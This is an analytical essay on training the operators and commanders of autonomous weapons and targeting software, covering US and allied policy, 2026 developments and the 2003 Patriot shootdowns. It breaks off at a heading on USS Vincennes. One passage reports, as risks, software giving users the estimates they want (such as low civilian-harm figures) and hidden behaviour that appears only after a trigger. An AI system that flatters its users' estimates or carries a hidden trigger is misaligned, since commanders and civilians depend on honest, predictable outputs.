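# Training the operators of military autonomous systems as well as their commanders, and who answers when a system does wrong

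## What operators and commanders do, and what the rules say about training them

Armed forces now field weapons that pick and attack targets by themselves, and software that recommends targets to people. A *commander* has the authority to decide whether a unit will use such a system, and where, when and within what limits. An *operator* runs the system, supervises it, or can stop it while it is working. Most discussion of training and blame concerns the commander, but the operator is often the last person who could prevent a wrongful attack. It is not obvious how much operators need to know about the system to do that.

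### One air-defence battery, two jobs

In a surface-to-air missile battery, for example, a radar feeds a computer that tracks everything in the nearby sky and labels each track friendly, hostile or unknown. The commander makes most decisions before any aircraft appears: what the battery will protect, such as an airfield, which airspace it covers, what an aircraft must do before the crew may treat it as hostile, and whether the computer may launch missiles on its own. The operators watch the tracks on screens in a cabin, try to identify those that do not answer the battery's electronic query, report anything that looks wrong up the chain of command, and launch a missile or stop a launch.

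How much operators decide depends on the system's mode, though the hardware and crew are the same in both. In semi-automatic mode, the computer proposes a shot, and no missile launches until an operator presses the button. In automatic mode, the computer fires at whatever meets its criteria unless an operator intervenes, and the crew may have only seconds to do so against an incoming ballistic missile.

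Militaries call the semi-automatic arrangement a human "in the loop" and the automatic one a human "on the loop". *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, quotes American targeting doctrine that draws much the same distinction between systems "in which a human initiates actions" and "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

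Operator and commander are functions, not ranks. The officer in charge of the cabin may lead the crew and also work a console. He acts as a commander when he permits automatic mode, and as an operator if he fails to stop a launch ten minutes later.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support software

In automatic mode the battery is an *autonomous weapon system*, meaning a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) says the person at the console "may not know precisely which target will be struck", or when and where. A remotely flown drone may fall outside the definition, since a human can make every targeting decision. An autonomous weapon does not have to contain artificial intelligence.

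Governments and campaigners word the definition of an autonomous weapon differently. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described this lack of agreement as a critical gap in American policy. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) includes any system that selects and engages targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. A working paper by the United States and Canada adds the condition that, before activation, the operator "does not identify a specific target or targets for intended engagement". The battery in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under either definition.

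A *decision-support system* is software that recommends targets or courses of action to a human, who decides whether to act. Many rules treat such software more lightly than a weapon because the human is, in principle, fully in the loop. But a person who approves every recommendation has in effect let the software choose, so the distinction is less clear than it seems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, goes further and treats the kill chain (the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, the definition, doctrine, tactics and training all need updating.

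The best-known example of such software is Lavender, though accounts of it are disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that it produced lists of suspected militants in Gaza. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, recounts the claim that personnel approved its recommendations after about twenty seconds and treated them as equivalent to human analysis. The Israeli military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and called the published figures "baseless in fact".

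If the reports are right, they describe *automation bias*, which means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Twenty seconds is a short time to consider killing someone, but to tell whether the officer relied on the system too much, one would also need to know how often it was wrong and what the officer could have checked with more time. The error rate is among the things in dispute.

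The opposite mistake is *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting a system's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Suppose the battery's computer once mistook a flock of birds for a missile. An operator who remembers this might dismiss the next, correct alarm because the radar picture looks like birds to him. Training that only tells operators to distrust the machine could make this aversion worse.

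### The law of war, and what it means to answer for something

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs fighting, matter most here. *Distinction* requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The rule of *precautions* requires the parties to take every feasible step to verify the target and spare civilians.

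In the battery, the commander does much of this work in advance. He draws the zone away from an airliner route, or forbids automatic mode while civil traffic is flying. But he has to estimate what will be in the sky later. The operator sees the actual track, and if an airliner has strayed into the zone, the battery crew in the cabin may be the only people able to notice.

When the crew does not notice, people ask who was "responsible", which can mean several things. *Accountability* means being required to explain one's conduct and to bear consequences if it fell short. *Moral responsibility* means deserving blame. *Legal liability* means that a court or other authority can impose a penalty or order compensation. Often one of these applies without the others. If another unit sends the battery a false track and the operator shoots down a friendly aircraft, he must give the inquiry a full account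 of what he did. If nothing on his screens could have warned him, he deserves no blame and a prosecutor would have little to charge him with, but his state may still owe compensation. An officer might also lose his post for sloppy supervision that broke no criminal law.

### What the rules require

Most discussion of American policy starts from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023 with its core unchanged, as Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. The directive covers both commanders and operators, requiring anyone who would "authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to act "with appropriate care" and in line with the law of war, treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. It also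 requires that design and training leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

Neither phrase has a fixed meaning. West (2024), a Canadian law scholar and former armoured officer, notes in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* that "appropriate care" is not a standard in humanitarian law or international criminal law. West takes it to mean that commanders and operators make conscious decisions in each case. Those decisions should draw on how the system functions, their training on it, what they know of the target and its surroundings, and the law.

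The word "judgment" is also deliberate. Many states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that came out of United Nations talks in 2014. The United States declined to adopt it, arguing that an operator can have complete control of a weapon and still use it badly. The American standard is human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" a unit employs the weapon, and the right amount varies by weapon and setting.

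The point about control is a good one, but the alternative shifts the emphasis from operators to commanders, since commanders mostly decide how, when, where and why a weapon is used. In West's summary of the American position, a force may use a weapon that makes its own targeting decisions so long as its commander is capable and exercised appropriate judgement in choosing to deploy it. The summary omits the operator, whom the directive includes alongside the commander. The phrase about appropriate judgement does not specify what judgement an operator can exercise once a system is in automatic mode, apart from deciding whether to stop it.

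The second text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, is a non-binding international statement that the United States developed in 2023. By September 2024, 54 states had endorsed it. Three of its ten measures bear most directly on accountability. Among them, measure E provides that states should ensure that "relevant personnel exercise appropriate care" in developing, deploying and using military AI, and measure F calls for methods, data and documentation that defence personnel can audit.

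Under Measure G, states should train "personnel who use or approve the use of military AI capabilities". This covers both operators, who use the systems, and commanders, who approve their use. They should be trained to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems", to enable them to make judgements that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

Measure G sets no syllabus, hours or test to define "sufficiently", and it leaves open whether an operator needs the same understanding as the commander, less, or a different kind. West cites the political scientist Heather Roff for a stricter reading of what human judgement requires, under which the people who deploy a system must understand how it will behave in realistic conditions, and the state must have tested it enough to know. That understanding depends on the testing, because instructors can't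 teach a crew how a system behaves in heavy jamming if it has never been tried in those conditions.

British and NATO texts, which The Cove compares with the American one, use similar language, including the word "appropriate". The Ministry of Defence's rulebook on AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (November 2024), requires "appropriate human oversight", while a broader British policy paper refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles (2021, revised 2024) call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The formulas imply different procedures and training, but the underlying law of war is the same.

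Australia had not yet settled on a formula of its own when The Cove published its comparison in 2026. The article illustrates this gap with a commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner country's software. One remedy it proposes is a spoken drill in which the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model used and a flag for where the data came from, and the commander acknowledges each item before deciding. The drill needs few resources and is probably useful, but it works only if the operator understands the meaning and limits of a confidence score of 0.94. The article's main training proposal, though, is a course module for officers, at entry and at staff college.

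### What changed in 2026

The American directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. CSIS notes that the memorandum also orders a yearly review, which puts the directive on a fixed cycle for the first time. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the memorandum requires AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* reports that it also requires expanded training. The deadline passed in early September, and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* reported late that month that the Pentagon had still not released a new text. None appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023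 wording is the one to use for now.

The April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon did not announce, has a new chapter that describes a future shift from humans who initiate actions to humans who monitor them. According to the chapter, the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a story NDTV carried, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. These statements can both be true, since the chapter describes a possible future and the official was describing the present. If that future arrives, more operators will spend their time as the battery's crew does in automatic mode.

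The United States also appears to want to make operating autonomous systems a profession. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. The command is due to reach initial capability by October 2027. A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) set 4 December as the date for directing the services on "career fields and ratings for robotics" (a rating is a Navy enlisted specialty). Services that create such specialties will have to decide what to teach the people in them.

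Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that British defence officials were considering lifting the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official's reason was that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Semafor reported no change in the rules.

The United Nations talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026, a group of government experts finished a draft of what an agreement on autonomous weapons might contain. IANS, relaying the Washington Post, reported that the American and Russian delegations had a good deal removed from the draft on the last day, including a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack and language requiring weapons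 to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. Human Rights Watch said that references to explainability and traceability were also removed. The draft still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with the law.

Those deletions affect training as well as control. Operators can learn to anticipate a system only if it behaves predictably, and investigators cannot divide blame fairly unless someone can reconstruct why the system selected its target.

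The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of the 21st. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), states gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. More than 100 states wanted one, but decisions under the convention need consensus. Russia dragged out the talks and the United States did not support binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's coverage. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity, while the UN's disarmament chief said that a binding instrument was still possible.

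A binding international instrument specific to autonomous weapons is unlikely before 2028, and existing texts call for "appropriate" care and "sufficient" understanding but do not specify how much of either an operator needs. Should armed forces teach operators how these systems work, or is it enough to teach the commanders who approve their use? Who must answer for it when a system attacks someone it should not have?

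## The case for training operators too, and the case for training commanders first

Hardly anyone disputes that operators should be trained, and every force teaches them the steps for running a system. People disagree about whether operators should also learn how the system reaches its answers and where it goes wrong, and whether commanders should learn this before them or instead of them.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. An operator who knows only the procedure can accept or reject each label on his screen, but has no particular reason to do either. If an instructor has warned him about deserts, he will check labels there more carefully. If he also knows why the problem arises, he may suspect trouble in snow without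 having been warned about it. Writers who call for "understanding" often don't say whether they mean knowing where a system fails or knowing why it fails, which takes much longer to teach.

### Recent calls for wider training

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the think tank IAPS, ask the Pentagon to train the operators of decision-support software, the commanders who rely on it and the technical staff who maintain it. They point out that Directive 3000.09 does not cover such software. They say all three groups should learn about specific failures and how to reduce them. For example, an enemy may feed the software false sensor data, or the software may produce estimates that suit its users, such as a low figure for civilian harm. Analysts who defer to it for long enough may also lose the ability to make assessments themselves.

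An operator could catch some of these failures. If the software proposes a bigger bomb but the estimate of civilian harm stays the same, an attentive analyst can ask why. But the list also includes training data that an enemy has corrupted, and hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The memo describes the effects of corrupted data as hard to detect afterwards, so it is unclear what an operator would do with the warning. Both problems matter more to the people who buy and test the software. The evidence for the technical failures comes from experiments with commercial AI models, not from military operations.

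Training came up again on 16 September at a congressional hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that Joe Chapa, a research fellow in applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston, called for wider education about AI and specialised training for targeting and intelligence staff. Many of those staff are operators, because they run the software and pass its findings to the officer who decides.

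Another witness, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, doubted that a person supervising many systems can intervene in time. Suppose one operator watches twenty drones, and each signals ten seconds before it attacks. If five signal at once, he has two seconds to look at the picture from each, and better training will not give him more time. He needs fewer drones, or drones that break off unless he confirms the attack.

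### Five arguments for training operators

The most familiar argument for training operators is that they come last in the sequence leading to an attack. When an airliner strays into the air-defence battery's zone, only the operator can stop the attack, and he will not stop it unless he recognises that something is wrong. That takes some knowledge of how the system goes wrong, so the force should teach him this.

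Mysyshyn doubts the premise that the operator can stop the attack, and whether it holds depends on the system. The premise is weak for a battery in automatic mode with a ballistic missile on the way, and much stronger for decision-support software. In the case that Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine, an analyst picks a target from a ranked list and asks the software for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks again, and the software proposes a munition with a larger blast radius. The analyst has several chances to question what is on the screen, and probably minutes to do it.

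A second argument for training operators is that the commander relies mostly on their reports to know how a system is behaving, since he rarely watches the screens himself. If they miss a fault, they cannot report it, and he will make decisions based on a mistaken view of the system, however well he has been trained in AI.

Major Lucas Ziller, who worked with such systems as a battalion operations officer in the 82nd Airborne Division, describes the flow of information in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. At one launch site, a single processor could take in up to twenty sensor feeds at once, and a brigade might face hundreds. Software makes the first detections and ranks them. Specialists then check the important ones, discard the false ones and pass the rest to a commander or a shooter, so the commander is unlikely to hear about any that the specialists wrongly discard.

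In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls how such reports misled him. In August 2009 he was leading Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

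Ramos's decision depended on what his men told him, which fits the argument. But his men were Rangers, with about as much training as infantry get, and they still agreed on something false. Training operators reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. Agreement can be even weaker evidence when software is involved, because three analysts who read the same program's output are giving the commander one observation three times. An analyst who knows this can at least warn the commander.

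Commanders and operators could also learn together. Harrison, in *How to Ensure the Success of Military Artificial Intelligence Systems*, recommends that senior leaders join field experiments with the junior personnel who already use the tools. Harrison invests in defence start-ups and has an interest in getting prototypes into soldiers' hands. Even so, a commander who has watched operators struggle with a system will understand their reports better.

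The argument that operators need training because links fail and time is short rests largely on evidence from Ukraine. When an operator cannot reach his commander, or has no time to ask, he makes the decision himself, whatever his title under the rules. Operators who may have to make a commander's decisions should therefore learn much of what a commander knows about the system.

Jamming leaves the operator to decide, though, only if it cuts him off from his commander but not from the drone. If he loses contact with the drone, he can no longer do anything. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian forces use autonomy mostly for this situation, to guide a drone through jamming or over the last stretch to its target, and seldom to let it choose the target. The operator's last real decision is then whether to send the drone. To make it well, he has to know what the drone will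 do once he cannot correct it, which is a good reason to teach him how it behaves before the flight.

Training operators to decide is useful when they have too little time to ask the commander but enough time to think, which is perhaps ten seconds to a few minutes. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor leaves them less time than that. It destroys incoming drones without human approval for each shot, because in a mass attack the delay could get people killed. Nobody on the ground decides in those fractions of a second, so the interceptor's actions depend almost entirely on the rules that commanders set beforehand.

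Ukraine also shows how the number of targets affects an operator's attention. The Avengers platform, which analyses drone and camera feeds, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every fifty seconds. Ukrainian officials describe it as a filter for human judgement, and people still validate the targets. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts may end up approving whatever appears. The total alone does not show that this happens. Spending one minute on each identification would take 200 hours a week, or five analysts working forty hours each, while spending ten minutes would take fifty analysts. Training could help analysts divide their time, because those who know that the software confuses tractors with armoured vehicles can spend longer on a shape in a farmyard than on a tank in a trench.

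It is harder to say when units would find time for the course. The same article reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to seventy per cent of its drone operators in one week, and that some frontline units are at thirty per cent of their authorised strength. A brigade in that state will not send replacements away for a month, though it might spare them for a day.

The fourth argument is that people who understand a system use it better. In war, operators keep meeting situations that no instructor listed. Someone who knows why a system fails can apply that knowledge to a new situation, like the operator who suspects trouble in snow, but someone who has only memorised a list cannot. Forces want operators who can cope with new situations, so they should teach them why systems fail.

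Teaching operators how a system works may not enable them to predict what it will do. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American AI-policy group ARI, contrasts older air-defence automation with machine learning. When the older systems failed, investigators could work out afterwards what the program had done. Developers train modern systems on examples instead of writing out rules. Even the developers cannot reliably predict how such a system will behave in conditions unlike the examples, so a corporal with a week's theory cannot either.

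He might still learn to notice when conditions have changed and to trust the system less. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* warns that operators can find even this difficult. A little theory could also increase algorithm aversion, since an operator who half understands image recognition can always find a reason to doubt a correct label. Only experiments can show whether understanding helps on balance.

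The last argument is about fairness. Armed forces sometimes hold operators to account for failing to notice that a system was wrong. Nobody should answer for a fault they were never taught to see, so armed forces should teach operators to recognise these faults.

A force can also satisfy that principle by not blaming the operator. So the argument supports training operators only where they will have to answer for what the system does, which depends on the accountability model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to designate one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target. If that person is a commander, fairness gives little reason to train the operator. The argument is also open to abuse. A force could give every operator a two-hour lecture, collect signatures, and use them after an accident as proof that the operator should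 have known, which would leave the operator worse off than if there had been no lecture.

### Four arguments for putting commanders first

A commander can spare operators the hardest decisions by making his own in advance. If he forbids automatic mode while airliners are nearby, no operator has to recognise an airliner in four seconds. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* describes automated air defence as confined to a narrow envelope, with parameters that a human set in advance. If most of the risk depends on those choices, training the person who makes them prevents more harm per hour than training anyone else. An essay from the Marine Corps Association similarly argues that leaders must learn how and when to let machines exercise initiative.

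American law strengthens the case for training commanders first. According to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026), it makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain a force may use AI. A commander's own restrictions may therefore be the main limits on a system.

The argument for training commanders first is strongest for weapons that defend a fixed zone. Decision-support software is harder to limit in this way. Maven, the American system that finds possible targets and queues them for leaders to consider, requires a new judgment for every target, and operators are usually the first people to look at it. Even for the battery, if commanders settle most of the risk, that only shows that they should get the first hours of training. After forty hours, a commander will probably gain less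 from one more than an operator would from a first.

The second reason is cost. In *An AI-Ready Military Workforce*, an article in *Joint Force Quarterly*, Cruickshank (2023) argues that the cost of making people proficient rises exponentially with the level of technical skill. He also expects that most service members will only use AI-enabled equipment, far fewer will maintain it, and very few will design it. The number of people at each level should therefore fall steeply as the skill required rises. Cruickshank calls this five-group model "skills in depth" and compares it to army medicine, in which every soldier learns emergency procedures, each unit has medics, and surgeons work only at the trauma centre.

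| Group | What they do with AI | What they need to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Users, including operators | Run equipment that contains it | Basic concepts, and how to tell when the equipment is malfunctioning |
| Leaders and acquisitions staff | Decide which problems it suits, and what to buy | What it can do and how to evaluate it |
| Technicians | Maintain models and the data that feeds them | Hands-on skills such as adjusting a model and checking it against new data |
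| Functionaries | Do harder maintenance at higher headquarters, and build tools for particular units | Broader and deeper practice, often through a master's degree |
| Experts | Practise AI full-time | Usually a top-level degree and long experience |

The cost argument is a good reason not to turn operators into technicians, but it doesn't apply to teaching them where their own equipment fails. Cruickshank himself wants every user to learn this, and he suggests teaching it when a unit receives the equipment, because malfunctions differ so much from one system to another.

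The training time is also manageable. In a hypothetical force with 2,000 commanders and 50,000 operators, a forty-hour course would take 80,000 hours in total for the commanders and two million for the operators, which would strain any training budget. A two-hour lesson for the operators on how the equipment fails would take 100,000 hours, not much more than the commanders' course.

Cruickshank wanted to train leaders and acquisitions staff first, then give priority to users and maintainers as the equipment spread through the force. That equipment has spread since 2023. Lyngaas reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer described Maven as deployed across the whole department. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that the Pentagon wants to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from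 $225 million to $55 billion in one year. By Cruickshank's timetable, users should now get priority.

Some advocates would put the effort into design rather than training. A driver does not need to know how an engine burns fuel, because the car has a warning light. If a targeting system clearly showed when its output was uncertain, and would not run in untested conditions, operators would only need to learn what the warnings mean. A better design also helps every operator at once and does not rely on their memory. Pfaff (2026) leans this way in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College. He puts less emphasis on building technical knowledge than on arranging people, software and procedures to preserve human judgement and make uncertainty visible.

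A warning light on an AI system is less dependable than one in a car, because it often comes from the same software that made the mistake. The model trained on forests can mislabel a desert vehicle with high confidence, and then no light comes on. Pfaff also cites Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention to a machine that is nearly always right. Teaching operators theory won't keep them attentive, but regular exercises with planted errors might, and so might a display that makes them do more than watch.

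Design and training are compatible. *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons*, which defends such weapons against proposed bans, relies on both responsible design and experienced operators who know the law of war. Pfaff's own account is hard to reconcile with educating only commanders, because he thinks a combat unit's thinking is spread across its people and tools.

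The remaining argument for training commanders first is that operators' knowledge of a system does not last. When developers update the software, the system's failures change, and what an operator learned in spring may be false by autumn. Out-of-date knowledge can be worse than none. If version 3 confused tractors with armoured vehicles and version 4 confuses buses instead, an operator who trained on version 3 will look out for tractors and accept the system's mistakes about buses. A commander's judgement about risk and law changes slowly, so teaching it is more worthwhile. Ziller agrees that AI-enabled systems may change significantly within a single campaign. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that he also expects the rules on autonomous weapons to change more often than they have.

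Ziller concludes the opposite. Because the systems keep changing, he wants the Army to create a permanent specialty for the soldiers who run them and retrain those soldiers throughout their careers. He would also teach officers, in less depth, because they need to understand what the systems can and cannot do. He is right that updates are a problem for commanders as well. A commander who authorises automatic mode because version 3 was good at telling jets from missiles is also relying on old information if the system has since been updated.

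Updates are a good reason not to give anyone a long course on the faults of one version, but a weaker reason not to train operators at all. A short briefing with each update takes little time, and the lesson that a system may fail in conditions unlike its training examples will still apply after many updates.

### What the evidence has to settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts. The argument that the operator can stop an error fails if, in real accidents, the screens didn't show the error or the crew had no time to act. The best-known accidents with automated air defence involve the American Patriot missile system and the Aegis system on warships. The inquiries into these accidents recorded a good deal about what crews saw and how long they had. The inquiries may also show whether the harm came mainly from how commanders had set up the system or from how operators ran it.

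Accidents are less useful for deciding whether understanding a system makes operators better, because nobody can rerun an accident with a better-taught crew. Testing this takes experiments in which one group gets an explanation of the system and another gets the same hours of ordinary practice. Researchers have to count the system's correct recommendations that operators reject as well as the wrong ones they accept. Otherwise, a course that only makes operators suspicious would look like a success.

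The case for design depends on whether operators failed because they lacked knowledge or because they were tired, overloaded or looking at a confusing display. If a clearer screen would have prevented the error, the force should probably pay for the screen first. If what operators learn about a system stops helping after its next update, even a good course will need repeating, and the cost argument applies again.

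## What air-defence accidents show about operator training

During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and the Army asked his laboratory to find out what had gone wrong. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues that in both cases the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

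### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March a Patriot computer classified an approaching Royal Air Force Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to a British inquiry quoted in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), the rules allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

It is not clear how much of this the computer did by itself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. The study doesn't identify these incidents, but a crew with a minute to decide was probably using that mode and confirmed the shot itself.

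Testers had already discovered that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Nobody corrected the fault or added it to operators' training, according to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, whom Ding cites. A crew that knew about the fault would have had reason to doubt the system's classification, though little time to act.

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

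Commanders now wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had the crews put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who was running the air battle from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot.

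Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. He needed to know that in automatic mode, "ready" means "fire". Courses written before the war could not have taught this, because commanders had invented the standby procedure only days earlier. The commanders needed to work out what the procedure would do in automatic mode and then tell the people running the system.

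An Army board of inquiry recommended that the director receive a reprimand from a general for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18. He does not say whether the Army issued the reprimand, and he mentions no disciplinary action over the Tornado.

### Training by drill

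Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are few other objects it could hit. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. The Army fielded it in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. After the war, the Army was confident in the mode, Hawley writes, and reduced both the experience of its crews and their training.

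That training consisted largely of what the Army's own board later criticised as "rote drills". A crew that completed the steps correctly could join the operational rotation. Hawley calls the result brittle, an engineering term for software that copes only with the situations its designers expected, and the crews had the same weakness as the computer they were supposed to correct.

Hawley sets out three requirements for using such systems prudently. Users must accept that the system can be wrong, and learn from experience when to trust it. Instructors must build expertise over time, through hands-on practice with hard cases. Developers must test designs with users while there is still time to change them. He also says that operators often need to understand how the control software produces the system's actions, not just know a list of its faults.

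The Army adopted some of this. Trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to query the system about its classification of a track. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, courses were not substantially longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Crews still had similar incidents when tests of new software departed from the script.

Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so the training explanation also vindicates him. Still, he thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect reliable supervision from crews whose job a general described to the laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this work.

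If he is right, better-taught operators will still miss things, and much depends on when commanders allow automatic mode. Hawley accepts automatic mode against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm a human crew, but not in a crowded and ambiguous sky. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force went further and forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units launched nothing more in that campaign. They were also lucky that no more ballistic missiles came, because these often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission.

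### Why most alarms can be false

During the 2003 campaign, Patriot faced nine missile attacks, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Suppose, for illustration, that the computer recognised all nine attacks and mistook 0.1 per cent of the friendly flights for missiles. It would raise 50 alarms, of which 41, or 82 per cent, would be false, even though the computer was right about 99.9 per cent of friendly flights.

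An operator who has heard only the 99.9 per cent figure will probably assume an alarm is almost certainly real. If he also knows the other numbers, he will give it an 18 per cent chance of being real and look for more evidence. If he can compare the track with the list of planned flights, and this rules out nine in ten false alarms but never a real missile, about four false alarms and nine real ones will remain. Each remaining alarm then has a 69 per cent chance of being real.

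The same habit would be dangerous in another war. With 900 missile attacks and the same error rate, only 41 of 941 alarms would be false, about 4 per cent, and an operator who paused over each alarm might get people killed. Operators therefore need to know roughly how often the system is wrong and what is likely to be in the sky that day, rather than learn a general rule not to trust the computer. They depend on their commander for much of what they know about the likely traffic.

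The 0.1 per cent figure is invented, and the example fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18, whose false track came from interference. But accepting alarms unchecked was not much safer in the real campaign, where, by Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft.

### The same automation in the Army and the Navy

Aegis, the air-defence system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, automates much the same tasks as the Army's Patriot. The Navy and the Army have run the two systems differently, so if their crews behave differently, the cause may lie in doctrine and training. The table draws on Kahn and colleagues, and on Hawley's account of how Army crews qualified.

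| | Patriot (US Army) | Aegis (US Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a track | A person or the computer can do it | The same, with several automatic functions that the crew can switch on separately |
| Firing | A person fires, or the computer fires unless a person stops it | The same two options |
| Doctrine | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine favoured decisions by the crew |
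| Training | Drills, and a habit of reacting fast and trusting the system | Manuals warned that equipment fails and stressed the crew's own responsibility |
| Qualification | Crews joined the rotation after completing drills | Several qualified officers and sailors share the work of identifying a track |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army built in a bias towards the machine, while the Navy built in a bias towards the human. The contrast is probably real, but part of their evidence is a 1991 Navy training manual, which may reflect lessons from the Navy's worst Aegis accident three years earlier.

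The manual also shows that doubting the equipment does not always make a crew more cautious. If an aircraft fails to answer Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, the manual warns that the equipment may be faulty and says the crew should get other aircraft to take a look. If there is no time for that, the crew must assume that the contact is an enemy, so a crew that distrusts its equipment and follows this advice exactly could still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

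### USS Vincennes, 1988

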